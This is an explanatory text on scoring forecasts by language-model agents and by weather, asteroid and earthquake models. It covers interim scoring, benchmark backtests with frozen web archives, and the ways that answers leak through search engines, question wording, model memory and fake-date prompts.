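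Asteroids provide many events to forecast, whereas there is only one Sun. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports 2,221 objects with some calculated chance of hitting the Earth. Asking whether a new object will still be on the list in 30 days is better than asking whether it will hit, since almost all of them will miss. In November, for example, one object joined the list and its impact probability had begun to fall by the end of the month, while another was already close to being removed. Each asteroid has its own orbit, so the outcomes should be less closely related than rain in neighbouring towns, but they are not fully independent because moonlight and bad weather can interrupt observations of many asteroids at once.

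### Scoring against later forecasts

An examiner can also score a forecast before the event, by comparing it with a later and better-informed one. Let p be the original probability, r the later one and o the outcome. If the later forecast is calibrated given everything known by then, including p, the expected scores are related by

average of (p − o)² = average of (p − r)² + average of r(1 − r)

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so on average the interim score (p − r)² ranks them in the same order as the final Brier score. The interim score is also less affected by luck. For the two forecasters who always said 50% and 60%, if the later forecasts average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard deviation of the score differences drops from 0.1 to 0.04. This reduces the number of questions needed from 784 to about 125.

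The method worked well for the asteroid 2024 YR4. A week after the estimated chance of an Earth impact peaked at 3.1%, better observations had practically settled the question, almost eight years before the asteroid could have hit. de Wit and colleagues note that telescopes on the ground would have needed two more years than the Webb telescope to settle whether the asteroid would hit the Moon.

Scoring early forecasts against later ones would have misled the examiner for years during Solar Cycle 25. Karak reports that almost all forecasts from 2015 to 2021 were too low. Someone who correctly forecast a peak sunspot number of 161 in 2019 would have had a bad interim score in 2021, while the panel's forecast of 115 would have looked good. ForecastBench had a similar problem when it scored unresolved questions against the crowd's latest estimate. Interim scores are safest when the later forecast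 uses new measurements and has a long record of good calibration, as when the examiner judges a ten-day weather forecast against a one-day forecast. The examiner should still replace interim scores with final ones once the outcomes are known.

### Keeping old models runnable

An examiner who collects a few hundred long-range forecasts in a model's first month can score them later without running the model again, even if it has gone out of use. A weekly test, by contrast, requires the same version of the model for as long as the test lasts. This is easy with open models, whose weights anyone can store, but access to a closed model ends when the company withdraws it. The testing centre in California kept some earthquake models running unchanged for 11 years, but those were small programs that needed only a list of recent earthquakes.

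A language model also depends on its search tools, its instructions and the software around it, so the examiner has to preserve these with the model. The model needs current data every week, or its forecasts may get worse because its knowledge is out of date. With both in place, an old version that still runs can answer the same questions as each new one, which allows a direct comparison between generations without the statistical links that ForecastBench has to use between its language models and the superforecasters of 2024.

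## Replaying past questions: Bench to the Future and the ways answers leak

Backtests avoid the long waits of prospective tests because the examiner already knows the outcomes. In this section, "model" means a language model unless otherwise noted, and an "agent" is a language model that can search the web and read pages before answering.

The strongest case for backtests is *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. When its engineers change a forecaster, they can get 1,907 scored answers within hours for about $2,000. In a live tournament they would wait months for a few hundred, and by then the news, the questions and the competing systems would all have changed.

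A backtest can also be repeated with the same questions and web pages, so two runs differ only in what the engineers changed. When FutureSearch moved GPT-5.5 from its own agent software to OpenAI's, the model's score improved by 0.009, at four times the cost. The equivalent switch made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at the same effort setting, so the GPT-5.5 result does not apply to models in general.

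Thousands of questions are useful because the best forecasters have such similar scores. FutureSearch's own system led the best single model in its comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003 on 1,810 questions. This implies a standard deviation (σ) of roughly 0.065 for the difference on one question. Detecting a lead (δ) of 0.010 then takes about 330 questions by the formula (2.8 × σ / δ)², and detecting a lead of 0.005 takes about 1,300. The smaller lead would take about a year to detect at FutureEval's pace, even if all the questions were independent.

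### A frozen copy of the web

For each question in the company's benchmark, Bench to the Future, the developers save tens of thousands of web pages before the outcome is known. An agent later forecasts as if it were on a simulated date, using a tool called RetroSearch to search the saved pages. The tool runs the agent's query through a live Google search, removes every page that is not in the stored collection, and writes new summaries from the stored text (FutureSearch, 2026).

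*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first edition, which had 299 questions. The second has 1,417 questions from October 2025, some about extreme weather, and about 10,100 pages for each question (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*). The third has 2,386 questions, asked as of late April or May 2026.

Wildman and colleagues describe their results as "comparable" to those of forecasts made with the live internet on unresolved questions. FutureSearch adds that the two methods rank forecasters similarly. Similar rankings are a weaker assurance than similar scores, because the ranking would stay the same if leaked answers improved every forecaster's Brier score by 0.05.

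Limiting a model to stored pages doesn't stop it from remembering outcomes from its training data, so the benchmark needs new questions as training cutoffs get later. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, with a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of later events on the October 2025 questions. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, very close to the dates of the newest questions, so FutureSearch checked it for the same problem in four ways. The model could not name the winners of five events in May, such as the Kentucky Derby. Its lead over other models was no larger on the questions closest to its training period. It made fewer near-certain forecasts than most models, and in its biggest wins, the sources that mattered were all older than the question.

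These checks make widespread recall of outcomes unlikely. But training a model up to May rather than January exposes it to more of the spring news, and FutureSearch acknowledges that this may make the model's research more effective.

### Leaks through the search tool

Many backtests use an ordinary search engine with a date limit instead of stored pages. Paleka and colleagues list several ways this fails, and *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds more examples.

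The simplest failure is a page updated after it was first published. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests, Google's date filter returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. An old article can also carry a sidebar with new headlines. Dates can be wrong too. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and found a page about the prize dated 14 January of that year.

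Even an unchanged page can leak information through its search ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. They can't prove that later events raised the institute's ranking, but its prominence would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

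An omission from a page can also reveal an answer. El Lahib and colleagues found a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which answers a question about whether the two countries would go to war before 2024.

Such leaks are common. El Lahib and colleagues used Google's date filter to collect about 100 pages for each of 393 settled questions. At least one page stated the answer for 41% of the questions, and at least one gave a strong hint or the answer itself for 71%. On 93 questions with a page that stated the answer, a model scored 0.242 when given only clean pages and 0.108 when given only the pages that leaked most. The second score exaggerates the usual effect of leaks, since a real search would mix a few such pages with dozens of clean ones.

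Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured the effect more directly. They recorded what search services returned for betting-market questions in September 2026, while the questions were open. After the outcomes were known, they ran the same searches again with date filters and had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from each set of results. This is what they found on 60 questions:

| Search results | Questions with the answer all but stated | Brier score |
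|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, repeated with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% in the first row are mostly either facts that were already public or false alarms by the model that judged the pages. Only Tavily appears both live and repeated, so its improvement of 0.087 is the cleanest estimate. The improvement for Serper, which returns Google's results, was not statistically significant.

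RetroSearch avoids updated pages but still has the ranking problem, because it keeps the order of a live Google search. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) avoid this in their own archive by ranking pages only with data from before the forecast date. They also allow live web search, but another model first checks each page for later information without seeing the question or the answer. A more careful version of this checker reviewed 3,087 pages again and found 14 that the first version had wrongly let through. At that rate, an agent that saw 20 such pages would have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one leak, though the leak might not help it.

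### Leaks through the questions

The choice of questions can reveal answers even to a model with no search tool. Paleka and colleagues examined a dataset of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could resolve by January 2024 only if the answer was yes, so a model that knows how the examiner chose the questions can answer it without knowing anything about Sudan. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early, and in another dataset at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

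Questions written from news reports can also give away their answers. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. The dataset's developers added altered questions with the opposite answer, but even simple classifiers could still answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

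Answers can also leak from one question to another when a model is trained on past questions. If a model is trained on a question about who won an election, and then on one about who would win the primaries months earlier, the first answer gives away much of the second, so the training rewards memory instead of forecasting. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then always knows what happened just before each event, so it practises only short-range forecasts.

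Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that these faults inflated any published result. Model rankings may also still be correct if the faults help all the models equally.

### Fake dates

Economists often test models on past years by telling them to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, proposes a check that doesn't require outcomes.

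One prompt sets today's date as 15 May 2005. It gives the US Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%), and asks for the interest rate a year later. Apart from these figures, the model must not use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and the same 2002 limit, but sets today's date long after the model's release. A model that follows the limit should give the same spread of answers to both prompts. If the spread differs, the model is probably using other information about 2005 and 2006.

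Reading a model's explanation is not enough to detect this. In one sample answer, the model cited only the Federal Reserve's behavior in the 1990s and reasoned that eight quarter-point rate rises would add about two percentage points in a year. That is exactly what happened, and the text doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it.

A second test moves the limit forward to the real forecast date, so the model is allowed to use what it knows about that period. A difference in results between the real and fake dates can also come from background that the prompt leaves out, such as the policy debates of 2005. The model would not have such background when forecasting events after its training data ends, so a backtest could overstate its accuracy even if the model knew no outcomes.

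Eliseev and Seleznev ran both tests on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using interest rates, inflation and growth, and no model passed either one. Failing is a reason to distrust a backtest, but it doesn't show how much leaked answers raised the score, and passing doesn't prove that no answers leaked.

The method would work well for weather. An examiner could give the model two weeks of temperatures from one station and ask it to predict the next day's temperature, once with the true year and once with a year after the model's release. The day and month would stay the same to preserve the season. The year should then make no difference to the forecast, apart from the effect of gradual warming.

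### Before and after the cutoff on Polymarket

If memory inflates backtests, a model should do better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared the two on 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket. The models received only the question. The earlier set had resolved by the end of 2024 and the later set from 30 June 2025 onwards:

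| Model | Brier score, earlier set | Brier score, later set | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.031 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |

All six models did better on the later set, whereas memory would have made them do better on the earlier one. The later questions were probably easier, since the Qwen models improved by 0.026 on average even though Li and colleagues count both sets as new to them. Those models' training data ends in about October 2023, and the question data go back to 2021, so some questions can't have been new. The Claude models improved by 0.022, so memory could have given them only a tiny benefit on the earlier set.

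The dividing line is also wrong for three of the four Claude models, because their training data runs past June 2025. Sonnet 4.6's runs to January 2026, so it may include half a year of events treated as new. Only Opus 4.1's training data ends before the dividing line, in March 2025, and its improvement of 0.028 is close to that of the Qwen models.

This result differs greatly from those of *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, in which models were far more accurate before their cutoffs, and LEAF, where accuracy on share prices was 147% higher for old dates. The most likely reason is that Polymarket has many minor questions about sport and cryptocurrency prices that few texts mention. Li and colleagues did find that prominent events were relatively easy in the earlier set and relatively hard in the later one. They attribute this to memory, but the larger Qwen model showed the same reversal even though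 most of the events should have been new to it, so memory may not be the cause.

On the 115 weather questions in the later set, three of the Claude models scored between 0.123 and 0.129, much better than their overall averages. These scores may not reflect skill, because if only 15% of the questions resolved as "yes", a constant forecast of 15% would have scored 0.128. That share is plausible because Polymarket often has separate questions for different ranges of a city's highest temperature, and only one range can be right.

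### Which leaks affect natural events

Natural events are open to most of the same leaks:

| Leak | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | An earthquake that thousands of articles describe | Events after the model's release |
| Updated page | An article on a hurricane season, begun in spring and finished in winter | Pages stored at the time |
| Missing entry | A list of large earthquakes up to 2026 with none in the month in question | Pages stored at the time |
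| Wording | A question set in June 2025 that mentions Hurricane Melissa, the season's 13th named storm | Questions from a fixed grid |
| Early resolution | "Will T Coronae Borealis erupt before 2030?", which can resolve before 2030 only as "yes" | Periods that have fully ended |
| One event reveals another | Aftershocks in the training data of a model tested on the main shock | Training data that ends well before the test |

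A model's memory of past events is likely to be weak for ordinary days but stronger for destructive earthquakes and record heatwaves. A contaminated model would therefore seem best at forecasting extremes, where it is hardest to collect enough clean cases to check its skill.

Developers of a specialised weather model know what happened in the test year, so the answers can influence which version they choose even though the model has no access to search or news. Suppose they test 20 equally good versions on that year, and the skill scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score will overstate that version's skill by about 0.019 on average, even if no data from the test year was used in training. The Californian earthquake maps that beat the baseline in hindsight and then lost to it had a similar problem. Developers of language-model agents face it too, and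 FutureSearch admits that a team can overfit a benchmark by using it repeatedly.

Hints in the wording are the easiest leak to remove. An examiner could take 100 weather stations and every tenth day of the year, and ask whether each station's highest temperature that day will exceed its median for that date over the previous 30 years. That gives 3,700 questions, none chosen because something remarkable happened. Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark includes weather among its nine subjects, also used a fixed rule to set many of their thresholds from earlier data, but they acknowledge that some of their other questions were written with the outcomes visible.

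A grid also needs a rule for missing readings. A storm can destroy a wind gauge, so an examiner who drops the days without data will lose some of the strongest winds. Paleka and colleagues describe the same bias in questions about companies, because a firm that has closed gets less news coverage and so fewer questions. Even a carefully built grid does not prevent answers from leaking through a model's memory or search results.

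### A backtest first, then a live test

It makes sense for developers to use both kinds of test. They can compare versions on thousands of past questions, then enter the finished version in a smaller prospective test. FutureSearch does this and treats the live tournaments as the definitive test. It is less clear how much the backtests help. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, names several strong systems whose developers used backtests, but notes that developers who don't use them have also stayed competitive.

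The gap between a system's backtest and live scores can measure leakage, but only after adjusting for question difficulty. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a backtest and 0.100 on 64 live questions. The live questions were probably easier, or the system was lucky, since the unadjusted gap would imply negative leakage.

For weather, climatology from earlier years can provide the adjustment, since no later information can leak into it. Here is an invented example:

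| | Backtest, 2,000 questions | Live test, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology's Brier score | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Model's Brier score | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Improvement on climatology | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The model's raw score was only 0.03 worse in the live test, but the live questions were easier, so its improvement on climatology fell by 0.05, more than half of its apparent skill. A weather service's saved original forecasts would be an even better reference than climatology, because they also account for how predictable the weather was in each period.

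The live test limits the precision of this measure. If the improvement on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × 0.2 × √(1/2,000 + 1/300) ≈ 0.024

Even with an unlimited number of backtest questions, the margin would still be 0.023. A leak as large as the one Tao and colleagues measured for Tavily would show up clearly, but a leak of 0.01, which is as large as the differences between the best systems, would not. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take more than 1,500 independent live questions.

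A gap can also come from overfitting, or from a live season that happened to be hard for the model. To isolate leaks through the search tool, the examiner can save an agent's search results during the live test and repeat the same searches afterwards, as Tao and colleagues did. Because the model and questions are the same, a clear improvement must come from the new search results.

The saved results can also be used to backtest later models, as long as those models didn't learn the outcomes in training. GPT-6.1 Sol came out after Tao and colleagues' questions had resolved. Without any search results, it scored 0.266, within the four older models' range of 0.258 to 0.300, so there was no sign that it had learned the answers. But saved results test only how well a model interprets evidence it is given. When Tao and colleagues switched Gemini 3.8 Flash from one search service to another, its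 score changed by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four older models.
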